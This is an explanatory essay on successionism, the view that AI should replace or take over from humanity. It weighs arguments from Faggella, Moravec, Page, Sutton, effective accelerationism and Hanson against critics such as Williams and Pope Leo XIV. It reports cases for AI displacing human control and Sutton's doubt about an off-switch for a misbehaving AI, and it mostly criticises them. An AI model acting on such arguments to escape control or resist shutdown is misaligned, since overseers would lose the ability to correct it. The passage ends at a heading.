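# Would an "eternal hominid kingdom" of permanent human primacy be a bad outcome?

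## What the question asks and where it came from

An "eternal hominid kingdom" is a future in which humans, much as they are now, keep final control over the world forever and artificial intelligence (AI) remains their tool. Many people consider this permanent human primacy a good outcome. Daniel Faggella, who founded the AI research firm Emerj, thinks it would be a great loss because minds far beyond human ones might have lives of far greater value. The question has some urgency because several companies aim to build superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all mental tasks.

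Each part of the label has a parallel in Faggella's reported remarks. A WIRED report, reposted by the Center for Genetics and Society, quotes his message about a symposium he held in a mansion overlooking the Golden Gate Bridge. The event was "not on AGI that eternally serves as a tool for humanity" (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI at roughly the human level). Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) reports that he spoke against tying "all of our moral aspirations eternally to 23 chromosomes" at another symposium, in New York in September 2025. In *After AGI with Dan Faggella*, an interview with Koetsier soon after a conference in Panama in early 2024, he described a friend's view that a vastly superior mind would count for nothing because "it's not hominid".

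Faggella instead wants a worthy successor, a posthuman intelligence so capable and valuable that one would "gladly prefer that it (not humanity) determine the future path of life". A posthuman is a being, descended from humans or built by them, that differs too much from present humans to count as one. His definition of a worthy successor makes human approval part of the test, but he has also written one that doesn't, which Sutner quotes in *A vision of an AI future that might not include humans*. Under that definition, the successor has more capability, intelligence and ability to survive than all of humanity, and "(subsequently)" more moral value. "Subsequently" implies that moral worth follows from capability, which is a large assumption. An AI could meet the second definition even if no one would gladly put it in charge.

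Vox calls the people at the New York event successionists. Successionism is the view that AI should, or may rightly, take over from humanity. Some successionists object even to alignment, the effort to make an AI pursue the goals or values its makers intend, because they expect the AI to become morally better than its makers.

The case for succession builds on a more modest idea that many of its opponents share. This idea, known as cosmopolitan value, is that non-human minds and their good count too, whatever they are made of. A digital mind, meaning an AI or an uploaded human running on a computer, could then be a moral patient, a being whose interests count morally for its own sake. But someone can accept cosmopolitan value in full and still want humans to stay in charge, just as a country can respect the rights of foreigners without handing them the government. The cosmologist Martin Rees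 seems to go further. The episode of Faggella's podcast about him, The Trajectory's *Martin Rees*, is titled "If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside".

### Three choices that the debate runs together

People who argue about human rule are often answering different questions, one of which is how long it should last. Human primacy is permanent if it never ends and provisional if humans may later give it up. Faggella told Koetsier that Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern machine learning, wants to keep a human core of values for now but is open to a gradual ascent beyond humanity. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who works on AI safety and the friend from the "hominid" remark, is not open to this. On the podcast The Great Simplification (2026), he said that a pause is not enough and that general superintelligence needs a permanent ban. Bengio and Yampolskiy could probably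 support many of the same rules for the next decade or two. They disagree about what should happen afterwards and how much to fear lock-in, a state in which some values or rulers become fixed for a very long time and nobody can change them.

The question also leaves open what kind of humans would rule. The philosopher Toby Ord holds that preventing human extinction should be a top priority for the world, but he does not favor an eternal hominid kingdom. In a passage that Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* quotes, he writes that "forever preserving humanity as it now is may also squander our legacy". Transhumanists go further and want to remake the species, with longer lives, better brains and perhaps uploaded minds. Pope Leo XIV, by contrast, called it a duty "to remain profoundly human" in his 2026 encyclical.

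The word "humanity" is ambiguous in this debate. Truthdig accuses transhumanists of using it for both *Homo sapiens* and any posthuman descendants, so that the species could disappear without "human extinction". In that broad sense, humans could rule forever in a world with no present-day humans in it. Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, makes a related complaint about the newer term "successionism", which many people in Silicon Valley reject while still wanting posthumans to replace the biological species, provided that those posthumans are transformed versions of themselves. The complaint is fair, but using one word for both views would also hide the difference between a person who chooses to change and lives on and a person whom a machine displaces.

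Humans could also lose control without being replaced. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) reports a conversation with someone who builds AI at one of the large laboratories and expects a "(hopefully benevolent) AI God" to rule over everyone. People would live on but permanently lose the power to decide, which the builder thought much better than his greatest fear, that everyone might die. The AI company researcher whom the Vox reporter met after the New York symposium also expected human primacy to end, but he was content for humans not to survive at all. He reasoned that AI systems have learned from human text and that something of the human spirit would live on in them. An argument against extinction is therefore not enough to support human rule. That requires a further premise, such as that people have a claim to govern themselves even if another ruler would treat them well.

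### Faggella's matrix

Faggella charts these disagreements in his own three-by-three grid, the Intelligence Trajectory Political Matrix, which he presented at the Panama conference. The hosts of London Futurists' *The Political Singularity and a Worthy Successor, with Daniel Faggella* (2024) liked it because it offers more options than just "accelerationists" and "doomers".

The columns show the future a person hopes for. Under preservation, nobody ever builds anything that goes beyond humanity, including brain-computer implants, and international law would forbid such things much as laws forbid human cloning. Progression allows enhanced brains and even strong AI, but mostly as a tool, and human identity and values remain central. Ascension is the hope that intelligence will rise as far above humans as humans have risen above the first molecules of life.

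The rows show how to get there. Control means very tight national and international regulation. Collaboration resembles the present system of treaties and bodies such as the United Nations. Openness means no regulation, so everyone may build and share what they like.

| | 1. Preservation | 2. Progression | 3. Ascension |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A. Control** | A1: a strict ban on anything beyond humans (Yampolskiy, at the border with A2) | A2: AI as a tool under strict control | A3: a posthuman future under strict control |
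| **B. Collaboration** | B1: treaties that hold the line at present humans | B2: AI and enhancement with a human core, under treaties (Bengio) | B3: a coordinated path to a worthy successor (Faggella) |
| **C. Openness** | C1: no rules, and a hope that nobody crosses the line | C2: unregulated AI in the service of humans | C3: unregulated development towards posthuman minds (effective accelerationism) |

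Faggella placed Yampolskiy, Bengio and himself on the grid when he talked to Koetsier. Koetsier put accelerationists in C3, the corner for those who want AI to advance as fast as possible without restraint. Others can be placed roughly. Ben Goertzel, a veteran AGI researcher, argues for decentralized acceleration in a debate with Shapira, *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, which puts him in the bottom row and probably in C3. Dileep George of Google DeepMind belongs in the second column if the title of his episode on The Trajectory, "Keep Strong AI as a Tool, Not a Successor", is a fair guide. So does Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, who told the New York symposium that he wanted AI to be a tool for human flourishing.

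The two axes are not independent. As Faggella points out, people who favour preservation tend to move towards control, because it is very hard to stop the development of brain implants and AI without a strong authority. He sees authoritarianism as the danger in that row. C1 is therefore nearly empty, and anyone who wants the hominid kingdom to last has to say who would enforce it and for how long.

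On the grid, the hominid kingdom covers the first column and the part of the second in which people change little. But the grid doesn't represent time. Faggella puts himself in B3 but also says it may make sense to stay in B2 for a while. Bengio is in B2 and is open to moving on eventually. Someone who thought B2 should be permanent would also be labeled B2. The ascension column also doesn't separate a future in which humans merge with machines, or live alongside them, from one in which humans vanish.

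Two people can also share a cell of the matrix for unrelated reasons. Faggella explains Yampolskiy's position largely by what he values: his children, his bloodline, his own consciousness. Yampolskiy's own argument on The Great Simplification is about engineering. To control a superintelligence, he says, people would need a "perpetual safety machine" that never fails, however advanced the AI becomes and whoever attacks it, and complex software is not that reliable. Proof that control was possible would answer the engineering argument but not the one about value. Faggella would probably not mind this point, since he offers the matrix as a guide for conversation and wants to hear the reasons that led people to their cell.

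The matrix also doesn't describe what the AI industry thinks. When Koetsier asked Faggella where the nearly one thousand leaders he had interviewed usually fall on it, Faggella said most of them have no position on it. He said they expect their children to be using the family lake house in twenty years, perhaps with a better phone and a self-driving car, and they regard talk of posthumans as science fiction or find it too unpleasant to think about.

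### Moravec and the children of the mind

The idea that humans should make way for machines dates back to at least the 1980s. Its best-known early advocate is Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, who set it out in *Mind Children* (1988), *Robot* (1999) and an essay. *In Silicon Valley, the End of Humanity Has Always Been Part of the Plan* (Wright, 2026) dates the essay to 1987, and Truthdig dates it to 1989. It comes from a workshop held in 1987, whose proceedings were published in 1989. In the essay, Moravec gives humanity no more than another hundred years and says he does so "cheerfully".

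Moravec's reasoning starts from evolution. For four billion years genes competed by building better bodies, and eventually they produced a brain that could store and pass on knowledge without them. Most of what makes modern humans capable is passed on through culture. Machines can carry culture too, and they improve far faster than bodies do. Moravec expected that they would soon manage "their own design and construction" and would then no longer need the human society that had produced them.

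Someone could accept this forecast and be horrified by it. Moravec was cheerful because he saw the machines as humanity's offspring, descended from human minds if not from human bodies, and thought people could take pride in them. Parents help their children while they can and then step aside rather than run their lives for ever, and Moravec thought humanity should do the same. He also expected that little need be lost, since human minds could move into machines, so his work already blurs the line between being replaced and being transformed.

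The moral argument rests almost entirely on the comparison with parents, which is weaker than it looks. Parents normally step back after years of watching their child's character develop, and their species does not have to die out for the child to flourish. They would also hesitate to give their home to a child who intended to destroy it. The fact that an AI descends from us therefore does little to show that it should replace us. Faggella recognises this difficulty. He told Koetsier that he did not believe a worthy successor would "come automatically" from the first strong AI that somebody ran on enough chips. He keeps Moravec's idea of an honourable exit, and spoke to Sutner of "a nice way of bowing out", but he adds the condition that the successor be worthy.

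### Page, Musk and the word "speciesist"

The other origin is a private argument in the 2010s, in which Larry Page, co-founder of Google, is supposed to have called Elon Musk a "speciesist" for siding with humans against digital minds. Speciesism means giving a being's interests less weight only because of its species, and philosophers had used the word mainly when discussing the treatment of animals.

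The accounts agree on the insult but little else. Walter Isaacson's biography *Elon Musk* (2023) places the quarrel at Musk's birthday party in Napa Valley in 2013, while Vox dates it to 2015. In a 2023 television interview, Musk described late-night conversations at Page's house in Palo Alto. All three accounts may be true if the two friends had the same argument more than once, which seems fairly likely.

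The main source for Page's side is the physicist Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0* (2017). In Tegmark's account, Page sees digital minds as the "natural and desirable next step" in the evolution of the cosmos and is nearly sure that things will turn out well if people leave those minds free. He also thinks that life will have to be digital if it is to spread through the galaxy. The wording is Tegmark's summary of a position that Tegmark named digital utopianism, though Truthdig and many others quote it as Page's own. Tegmark also reports that Musk kept asking why Page was so confident that digital life would not destroy everything people care about.

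Musk repeated his version under oath on 28 April 2026, in his lawsuit against OpenAI in Oakland. TechCrunch's *At his OpenAI trial, Musk relitigates an old friendship* gives the most detailed account. Musk testified that he had raised the possibility that AI would wipe out humanity, that Page said this would be "fine" so long as AI survived, and that he thought Page's attitude was "insane". Courthouse News reported that Musk was most animated at this point in his testimony. He also told the jury that OpenAI would not exist without the insult, a story that Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) calls "oft-told".

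The oath adds some weight to the story, but Musk had an interest in it. His suit accused OpenAI of betraying its founding mission (Fortune, 2026), and a founding moment in which he stood up for the human race suited that case. OpenAI began in December 2015, so a quarrel that summer could have triggered its founding, while one in 2013 would have been a slower influence at best. Whenever the quarrel happened, Musk had voiced his worry by 3 August 2014, when he wrote on Twitter that he hoped humans were "not just the biological boot loader" for digital superintelligence (Arena Magazine, *The Silicon Man*). A boot loader is a small program that starts a computer's main system and is then no longer needed.

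Musk is an odd defender of the hominid kingdom, since he founded Neuralink, a brain-implant company, partly so that people could merge with AI. Truthdig concludes that he and Page disagree only about what should replace the species. If Musk's account is even roughly right, that goes too far, because the two also have a large disagreement over whether the people now alive survive the change.

Accounts differ on what Page was accusing him of. Courthouse News describes a speciesist as someone who prefers humans to digital life-forms. In Tegmark's narrower account, a speciesist is someone who treats some forms of life as inferior *just because* they are made of silicon and not carbon. This narrower charge applies to someone who grants that a digital mind can suffer and flourish as a human can but still gives its welfare less weight. It does not apply to someone who merely objects to being wiped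 out, since a digital mind could object to that too.

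## Why some think permanent human rule would be a loss

Faggella's main argument doesn't depend on calling anyone a speciesist. Someone could give a digital mind's interests exactly as much weight as a human's and still, in his view, make a terrible mistake by keeping humans in charge forever. Most of the loss he has in mind consists of good things that would never come to exist. Pieced together from his talks and interviews, the argument goes like this:

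1. Most of the value the universe could hold is still undiscovered, including kinds of experience that no human can imagine.
2. Humans as they are can reach only a little of it.
3. No species lasts unchanged, and humans won't either.
4. So fixing human control forever would forfeit the rest.

As evidence that so much value is undiscovered, he cites life's climb from its first molecules, which he also uses to explain the ascension column of his matrix. He told Koetsier that a human life is far richer than whatever a wiggling amino acid has, and he presumes that at least as much richness lies above humans as below them. To show how little of it humans could reach, he notes that nobody lets goldfinches or roly-poly bugs set policy on criminal law or sewers. In a world of planet-sized computers, he expects to matter about as much as those animals do. At best, he hopes the great intelligence will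 show him a bit of charity by uploading him into a "sugar cube" of computing hardware. A trillion years of bliss might pass there in six hours of Earth time, until the intelligence finds something better to do with the hardware.

Faggella's ladder starts with the amino acid, which is a poor starting point because it presumably experiences nothing. He also chose the steps by looking back from humans, but evolution has produced many organisms, such as tapeworms, that don't fit this progression. Still, a dog can't enjoy a novel, and it would be a strange coincidence if the human brain were the first able to have every good experience there is. Some value therefore probably lies beyond human reach, but the claim that most of it does is a guess, because nobody knows how much there is.

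The claim that no species lasts unchanged fits poorly with the conclusion that permanent human rule would be a loss. If the claim is true, an eternal hominid kingdom is impossible, and trying to maintain one could at most delay a successor. The claim makes more sense as an argument that refusing a successor won't preserve humanity as it is, and that humanity may end with nothing to follow it.

Humans can also allow others to experience things they can't experience themselves. Parents who can't play the violin can still pay for their children's lessons, and human rulers might permit or even build minds that surpass their own. Faggella's argument is therefore much stronger against the eternal hominid kingdom, where AI stays a tool by definition, than against human primacy in general.

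### What would make a successor worthy

At the San Francisco symposium in June 2025, WIRED reported, Faggella said a successor must have both consciousness and autopoiesis. Without consciousness, the capacity to have experiences, a successor could fill the galaxy with machinery and nobody would be there to enjoy it. Biologists coined "autopoiesis" for the way a living cell keeps producing its own parts, but Faggella uses it more broadly for the power to keep evolving and creating new kinds of experience. A successor that lacked this power might repeat the same pleasures forever, which would also be a lock-in. He calls his wider outlook axiological cosmism (axiology is the study of value), which holds that intelligence exists to enlarge what is possible and valuable, and that serving human needs is not its final purpose.

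Today's General Counsel's *AI Experts Gather to Brainstorm Humanity’s Future* (2025) reports that about 100 people attended a gathering on humanity's future. According to Tangermann's *Top AI Researchers Meet to Discuss What Comes After Humanity*, Faggella said he organized the event because the big laboratories know that AGI is likely to end humanity but have incentives not to discuss it. Other speakers suggested that AI might find deeper, universal values that humans have never known. They also wanted people to teach machines to pursue "the good", and warned against enslaving something that can suffer.

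Faggella described the gathering as, if anything, "an advocacy group for the slowing down of AI progress". Although he wants humanity to have a successor, this position follows from his premises. If nearly all future value depends on which successor takes over, the wrong one would eliminate almost all of that value, whereas a century's delay would reduce it only slightly. By his own reckoning, a race that ended with a mindless AI in charge would be at least as bad as the hominid kingdom. It would probably be worse, since no one would be left to try again.

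He put the argument more poetically at the New York Academy of Sciences that September. He said consciousness may be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe, and described it as a flame that humanity currently carries. If AI could carry it much further, he asked, shouldn't people let it? Vox reports that the audience, which included staff of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, applauded loudly. Over drinks afterwards, a biologist looked forward to merging humans with AI and added that only a select group would make it through.

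### Who judges, and how would they know?

Shapiro (2026), in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, asks by what standard anyone could declare humanity inferior, unworthy and irredeemable. He thinks Faggella's position requires all three judgments. It requires less than that, because a person can admire humanity and still believe that something better is possible. But the question about the standard is a good one, and it is harder for Faggella to answer than for most, because he thinks humans can grasp very little of the value at stake. If he is right, the people who must "gladly prefer" the successor are badly placed to judge it.

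He can partly answer this by pointing out that people can recognize a better mathematician without being able to find the proofs themselves, because they can check the results. But nobody can check an experience this way, and a machine built to win approval could describe wonderful experiences it never had. Forethought, a research organization, mentions another possible standard, which is what people would want if they were ideally reflective. Many philosophical views equate this with what is objectively valuable. This standard would answer Shapiro in principle, but nobody can consult these ideal judges, so in practice someone would have to speak for them.

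Most people today are unconvinced. Shapiro doesn't expect even a sizable minority to go along, and Faggella told Brad Carson in New York that they were probably in the only room in the country where most people disagreed with Carson. This doesn't rule the idea out, because people who reject it today might warm to an actual candidate later, but the approval in Faggella's own definition is a long way off.

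Consciousness is a harder requirement to check. Asking an AI whether it is conscious settles little, since language models learn from text by people who describe their inner lives, and companies then train the models in how to talk about themselves. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic ran a more informative test in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025). Lindsey inserted the internal pattern for a particular concept into a model while it was running and asked whether it noticed an unusual thought. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best performers, detected and named the concept about a fifth of the time. This suggests that a model's reports about itself sometimes track what is happening inside it, but such tracking doesn't establish consciousness, since a thermostat also tracks its own state in a crude way and few people think it has feelings.

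Another approach is to look at how the system works. *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems* (2025), by Butlin, Long, Bengio and colleagues, derives features to look for from the leading scientific theories of consciousness. One theory, for instance, ties consciousness to a "global workspace", which has limited capacity and sends information to many specialized processes at once. An AI with more of these features is a stronger candidate for consciousness. The method gives degrees of confidence rather than a verdict, and it assumes that the right computation is enough, whatever hardware runs it. According to a rival theory, integrated information theory, computation is not enough. Consciousness depends instead on a system's physical structure of cause and effect, and on that view an ordinary digital computer would have almost none, however clever its software.

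Which theory is right therefore matters a great deal, and experiments on humans haven't settled it. In a 2025 study in *Nature*, the Cogitate Consortium had supporters of both theories agree on their predictions in advance, then recorded the brain activity of 256 people as they looked at images. The results contradicted important predictions of both theories. Testing an AI of an unfamiliar design would be far harder than testing people, who can say what they see.

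Faggella has interviewed people on different sides of this question on his podcast, The Trajectory. His episode with the philosopher Susan Schneider is titled "Intelligence Is Everywhere, Consciousness Maybe Not". Consciousness is also the condition in the title of his episode with Rees.

If people wrongly concluded that an AI was conscious, they might hand it the future and permanently lose everything Faggella cares about. The opposite mistake might mean keeping a suffering being as a tool, but people could free it when they found out. Anyone who took Faggella's own requirements seriously would therefore keep humans in charge until someone has a reliable test for consciousness.

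### Sutton: succession is coming anyway

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, doesn't make succession conditional on a worthy successor. He won the 2024 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for his work on reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns by trial and error from rewards. In *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 podcast interview by Patel, he argued in four steps that succession to AI, or to humans augmented by AI, is inevitable. First, no government or organization speaks for humanity, and there is no consensus on how to run the world. Second, researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works. Third, they won't stop at the human level. Fourth, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power over time.

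The last step, from intelligence to power, is the least secure. The physicists who designed the atom bomb did not end up in charge of it, and Sutton remarks that most of humanity has no say in who controls it. An AI far above human level might be different, but a general link between intelligence and power isn't enough to show that. The lack of a world authority is a political fact that could change. Shapiro doubts that AI succession is inevitable because he thinks people want to survive, so nobody will invest in a replacement for humanity. He raises the objection that people might hand over control one convenient step at a time without ever deciding to, but says only that he isn't convinced by it, so I would not put much weight on his argument.

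Even if succession is inevitable, it doesn't follow that it is good, or that when and how it happens doesn't matter. People don't draw those conclusions about death. The AI builder whom Teslo met thinks that nobody can now stop superintelligence, but still says of the "AI God" that "it's not my preferred outcome". Sutton also distinguishes what is inevitable from what is good. He says that some possible successions would be bad, and he gives separate reasons to welcome the change. One is that understanding the mind is a very old human ambition, and fulfilling it would be a triumph. Another is that designed minds would begin the universe's fourth great stage, after dust turned into stars, stars made planets and planets gave rise to life. Living things have so far copied themselves without understanding how they work, whereas designed minds could understand and redesign themselves.

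This is a reason for awe, but a new stage isn't necessarily better. Patel objected that the Nazis were human too, and that nobody would calmly hand power to a future generation of them. He also said that a Russian who wanted change in the 1900s should have asked what kind before joining the Bolshevik Revolution. He proposed that we act toward AI like sensible parents, who don't plan their children's careers but do try to make them honest and unwilling to do harm. Sutton asked whether there are any values everyone can agree on, and called it "kind of aggressive" to insist that the future go one's own way.

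He did agree that change should be voluntary, not imposed on people, and called this a very important point. But it fits awkwardly with his argument, which starts from the claim that humanity has no way to decide such things together. If so, the succession he predicts would affect billions of people who never agreed to it. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* reproduces less cautious remarks of his from *The Wall Street Journal*. He compared AIs to children, asked who would want a button to turn off a misbehaving child, and said, when asked about AIs wiping out humanity, that he saw nothing "sacred about human DNA". Objecting to people being wiped out does not require believing that their DNA is sacred.

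### Effective accelerationism: the universe wants it

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, also appeals to the direction of the universe, but claims to find it in physics. Its founder is the physicist Guillaume Verdon, who wrote as Beff Jezos. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (Jezos and bayeslord, 2022) starts from the physicist Jeremy England's hypothesis of dissipative adaptation. When energy flows through matter, the matter can rearrange itself in ways that capture more of that energy and release it as heat. On this account, life began as such a process, and intelligence does the same thing better because intelligent creatures find and use more energy. A civilization that spreads through the galaxy would use even more. Verdon concludes that people should advance this process by building advanced AI as fast as possible, and has written that e/acc "has no particular allegiance to the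 biological substrate".

Even if the physics is right, it describes what matter tends to do, which doesn't show what people should do. A commenter in *What are some good critiques of e/acc*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, complains that supporters don't answer this objection and say instead that fighting the universe is pointless. That reply undermines the movement, because a tendency that no one can resist needs no help from activists. If people can resist it, supporters still have to give them a reason not to.

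Energy use is also a strange thing to value, since a forest fire uses a great deal of energy. A comment in *Alignment and succession* makes the general point that if a measure of value implies that a uniform cloud of gas is the best outcome, something is wrong with the mathematics. Verdon could reply that he cares about minds and that energy use is only a sign of them. But then it matters whether the AI has a mind.

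*Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists* quotes e/acc's claim that there is "no need to worry" about unconscious "zombie" intelligences, because they would be at a thermodynamic or evolutionary disadvantage. If this were true, it would solve Faggella's hardest problem, since competition alone would ensure that the successors were conscious. But the claim assumes that consciousness makes a mind more efficient, which nobody has shown. Consciousness might just as well be an inefficient feature of brains like ours. Faggella is right to be more careful here and not expect worthiness to come automatically.

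### Hanson: they are our descendants

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, also starts from evolution, but his argument is about family. In his 2023 Quillette essay *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children*, whose title echoes Moravec's, he says that future human-level AIs are "literally our descendants" rather than competing aliens. Evolution has made living things wary of coexisting rivals but indulgent towards their offspring, even strange offspring, so he thinks that fighting AIs for being strange is a huge evolutionary mistake.

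Hanson argues in *Who Are Your "Descendants"?* that AIs can count as our descendants even though they have no human DNA. He says "descendant" is a technical term in the general theory of selection, and inheritance through DNA is only a special case. He adds that something other than DNA has driven most human evolution for hundreds of thousands of years. The obvious candidate is culture, and AIs that learn from human writing inherit a lot of it.

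*Why I am not a successionist*, by Nina Panickssery, compares humans evolving from apes with a hypothetical case in which chimps raise llamas for meat, and the llamas become clever and morally good, peacefully sterilize the chimps and take over the planet. It treats the llama takeover as a different kind of process, and most people would probably agree. Hanson could reply that AIs learn almost everything from humans, while llamas learn nothing from chimps. This weakens the comparison, but his appeal to evolution still fails because, as with e/acc, what a process favors can differ from what people have reason to do. Natural selection would favor a man who spent his life donating to sperm banks, but few men feel that they are making a mistake by doing something else.

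His point about human descendants is stronger. Great-great-grandchildren might end up with alien values, just as people often fear AIs would. A medieval monk would find much of present-day life appalling, and in a few thousand more years human values could be further from ours than ours are from his. *Tales from the Drift Wars* describes Hanson's view that the fear of AI is part of a general fear of the future and of changing values. Forethought agrees that values will shift dramatically over long periods anyway, so strange values are not a drawback peculiar to AI. It adds that a handover to AI only has to be better than the default future, which is likely to be far from ideal.

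People who want permanent human rule in order to protect present values would also need someone to stop those values from changing, because human rule alone won't protect them. Many defenders of humanity dread that kind of lock-in.

Hanson also argues that people who fear AIs more than future humans owe a justification. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes on AI risk, sets out the reasoning in *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?*. People who worry about AI think AIs are more likely than future humans to murder everyone, overthrow governments or seize property, and more likely to have values that would leave the future almost worthless. Hanson thinks neither is true. If he is right, the extra fear is an arbitrary preference for one's own group. Carlsmith thinks the whole dispute depends on whether Hanson is right. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, flatly denies that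 AIs would have worthwhile values by default.

Some reasons for treating the two cases differently don't depend on group loyalty. Human tyrants have always needed soldiers, farmers and clerks, who could refuse to cooperate, but a sufficiently capable AI might need nobody. Human values also usually change over generations, while Patel worried about AI power "being attained this fast with entities we don't fully understand". These reasons would lose their force if AI became well understood and the change came slowly, so they support human control for some time but give little support for making it permanent.

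## Why others want humans to stay in charge

Many people who want humans to stay in charge would still want this even if AI became safe and well understood. They think it would be acceptable for humans to keep the future for themselves even if a machine were wiser, kinder and happier than any human.

### Value to whom?

Successionists say AI could be more valuable than humanity. Sigal Samuel, who reported on the New York symposium for Vox, objects that they don't say to whom it would be more valuable. She argues that no cosmic judge assigns value. "It's always value to someone", and humans are valuable to themselves. This directly challenges Faggella, because if the blissful minds he imagines are never created, nobody is deprived of that bliss.

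A successionist can reply that a successor would be someone too, and that its life would be valuable to it. They can also reply that if lives that never happen can't count as a loss, then nothing would be lost if everyone now alive willingly agreed to have no children, which few humanists would accept. So Samuel's question doesn't show that the future Faggella envisions would be worthless, but he still has to explain why present people should give up so much for beings who don't exist yet.

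The British philosopher Bernard Williams developed a fuller version of this defense with animals rather than AI in mind. In *The Human Prejudice*, he discusses the feeling that human life is absurd because the universe is so vast. He thinks this feeling confuses failing a test of cosmic importance with there being no such test to fail. People do care more about humans than about other creatures, but they needn't claim that humans matter more in any absolute sense, only that humans are "more important to us".

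Critics such as Peter Singer, a philosopher known for his defense of animals, call this speciesism and compare it to racism and sexism. Williams denies that the attitudes work the same way. Racists have rarely treated a person's race as a reason by itself. When they had to justify themselves, they made false claims about intelligence or character, which helped keep the system going. But "It's a human being" does work as a reason by itself, as when rescuers hear that there are people in a burning building and don't ask how clever they are.

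Williams admits that the preference might still be a prejudice, one so deep that nobody can give reasons for it. He therefore examines the critics' alternative. Singer judges the seriousness of killing by whether the individual has capacities such as self-awareness and rationality. Why should those capacities matter? If they matter because people care about them, the same reasoning supports humanity, which people also care about. If the world is simply better with them in it, the argument again relies on a cosmic judge, one that happens to favor what most humans have. Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, quotes Williams's joke that these capacities are then "being cheered on by the universe". Faggella faces the same question about consciousness and the power to create new experiences.

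Williams also considered a case close to succession, in which wiser and better aliens decide that the universe would be better off without humans. He suspected that people who think like Singer would have to side with the aliens or fall back on loyalty to their own species. He compared this loyalty to a people's attachment to its culture when another group wants to absorb it, though he knew how much violence such attachments have caused.

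Julian Savulescu, an ethicist who thinks people have duties to posthumans, replies that the difference from racism is accidental, because a racist could drop the false theories, treat race as a reason in itself, and be no less racist. Grau answers that an accidental fact about people can still be deep. This answer helps only a little, since racial loyalties have also been deep.

A successionist can also accept everything Williams says about the cosmos. A set of teaching notes, *Bernard Williams, The "Human Prejudice" ("privilege")*, points out that people can deny that humans matter more and still be judging from a human point of view. Someone who cares more about spreading consciousness than about the species has made no mistake about the universe. Williams can free people from a supposed duty to step aside, but Grau agrees that Williams has no real argument against someone who wants to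 step aside for the sake of spreading consciousness.

Williams didn't think loyalty to humans excused cruelty to other minds, because sympathy for animals is itself a human disposition, and people have reason to extend it. Grau, who defends Williams, finds the arguments against factory farming "utterly convincing" and allows that an animal's moral status could sometimes equal or exceed a human's. But the view gives little protection to minds that people don't find sympathetic, which could easily include a digital mind with no face.

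Williams's argument also doesn't support permanent human rule. He wrote that oppressed human groups eventually speak for themselves, but "the other animals will never come of age", so humans will always be their trustees. An AI might come of age. If it could ask for reasons and understand the answers, humans would have to justify their rule to it, which they never have to do with other animals. Under his argument, people may keep control for as long as they want to, but they don't have to.

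### The plastic forest

People can also distrust an offer of something better for reasons other than loyalty. One critic of successionism imagines a walker in a wood meeting a "forest successionist", who offers to replace the trees with plastic ones that have more of everything the walker likes about the real ones. The walker can't list everything that makes the wood good, and the replacement will lack whatever the list leaves out. Happiness, love and meaning are even harder to define, so a successor built to have more of them might only have more of what its builders managed to write down.

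The best reply to the story is that plastic trees would obviously be worse than real ones, so it is only a warning against bad improvements. Loggers cut down most of America's old forests long ago, and it is easy to imagine better forests than the ones that grew back. Most walkers would be delighted to find a forest with enormous trees, clear streams and no ticks. But the person who made this reply wouldn't want such a forest to replace every other forest on Earth, because variety is valuable too. By the same reasoning, people could welcome new kinds of minds without replacing the old kind.

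The critic also thinks people may defend their own share of the universe without first proving that they deserve it. Opponents reply that AI developers, and eventually AIs, could claim the same right, and then the strongest would win. That follows only if the right has no limits. A family may refuse to give up its house to worthier tenants, but that doesn't entitle it to the whole street. A limited right would protect people's lives and homes forever but leave most of the universe open to others.

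### Human dignity

Pope Leo XIV starts from the Catholic teaching that every human being has the same dignity because God created them. Nobody gains or loses that dignity through talent, age or illness, so a machine with greater abilities doesn't outrank anyone, even if its abilities one day exceed human abilities by as much as those exceed a goldfinch's.

Pope Leo XIV told AI scientists at the Vatican on 30 October 2026 that "machines are tools, not persons." The Pontifical Academy for Life and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against dangerous AI, organized the meeting, according to Catholic Culture's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI’s development*. In *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita* (2026), Leo quoted his encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*, which says AI systems have no experiences or body, feel no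 joy or pain, and don't know from the inside what love, work or friendship means.

He objected to giving AI rights or legal personhood because this could hide human responsibility, "leaving those who suffer harm to confront a faceless entity". He also said that decisions about human life, freedom and the use of force must always remain under human oversight, and encouraged governments to move towards a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. He answered those who think succession is coming anyway by saying that the future of AI depends on human choices, including the choice to refuse some uses of it.

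It is hard to hold a faceless entity responsible, as anyone who has tried to get compensation from a large company knows. But companies are legal persons, and courts can still sometimes hold their directors liable. Moral protection also doesn't require legal personhood. Many countries forbid cruelty to dogs without making dogs legal persons, and they could protect conscious AIs in the same way while holding the owners responsible for any harm the AIs cause.

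A successionist might ask why it matters that AI can't feel joy or pain if dignity doesn't depend on ability. Catholics can answer that this inability reflects what kind of thing a machine is, whereas a baby or a patient in a coma is a human being whatever they can do at the moment. But whether machines have experiences is still partly a factual question, and nobody has a test that could confirm that every machine people might build lacks them.

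Another reply is stronger because it accepts human dignity in full. Dignity forbids killing people or using them as mere things, but it doesn't obviously give them a right to govern the galaxy. Elderly parents, for example, don't lose their dignity when their children take over the family firm. Leo could answer that they might well lose it if strangers took the firm by force.

Leo comes closer than the others to supporting permanent human rule. "Certain decisions must never be delegated," he said, and human dignity doesn't expire. But Christians would say that the eternal kingdom belongs to God, and the decisions Leo listed all concern power over human beings, so he is asking for less than an eternal hominid kingdom.

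### A humanism that lets people change

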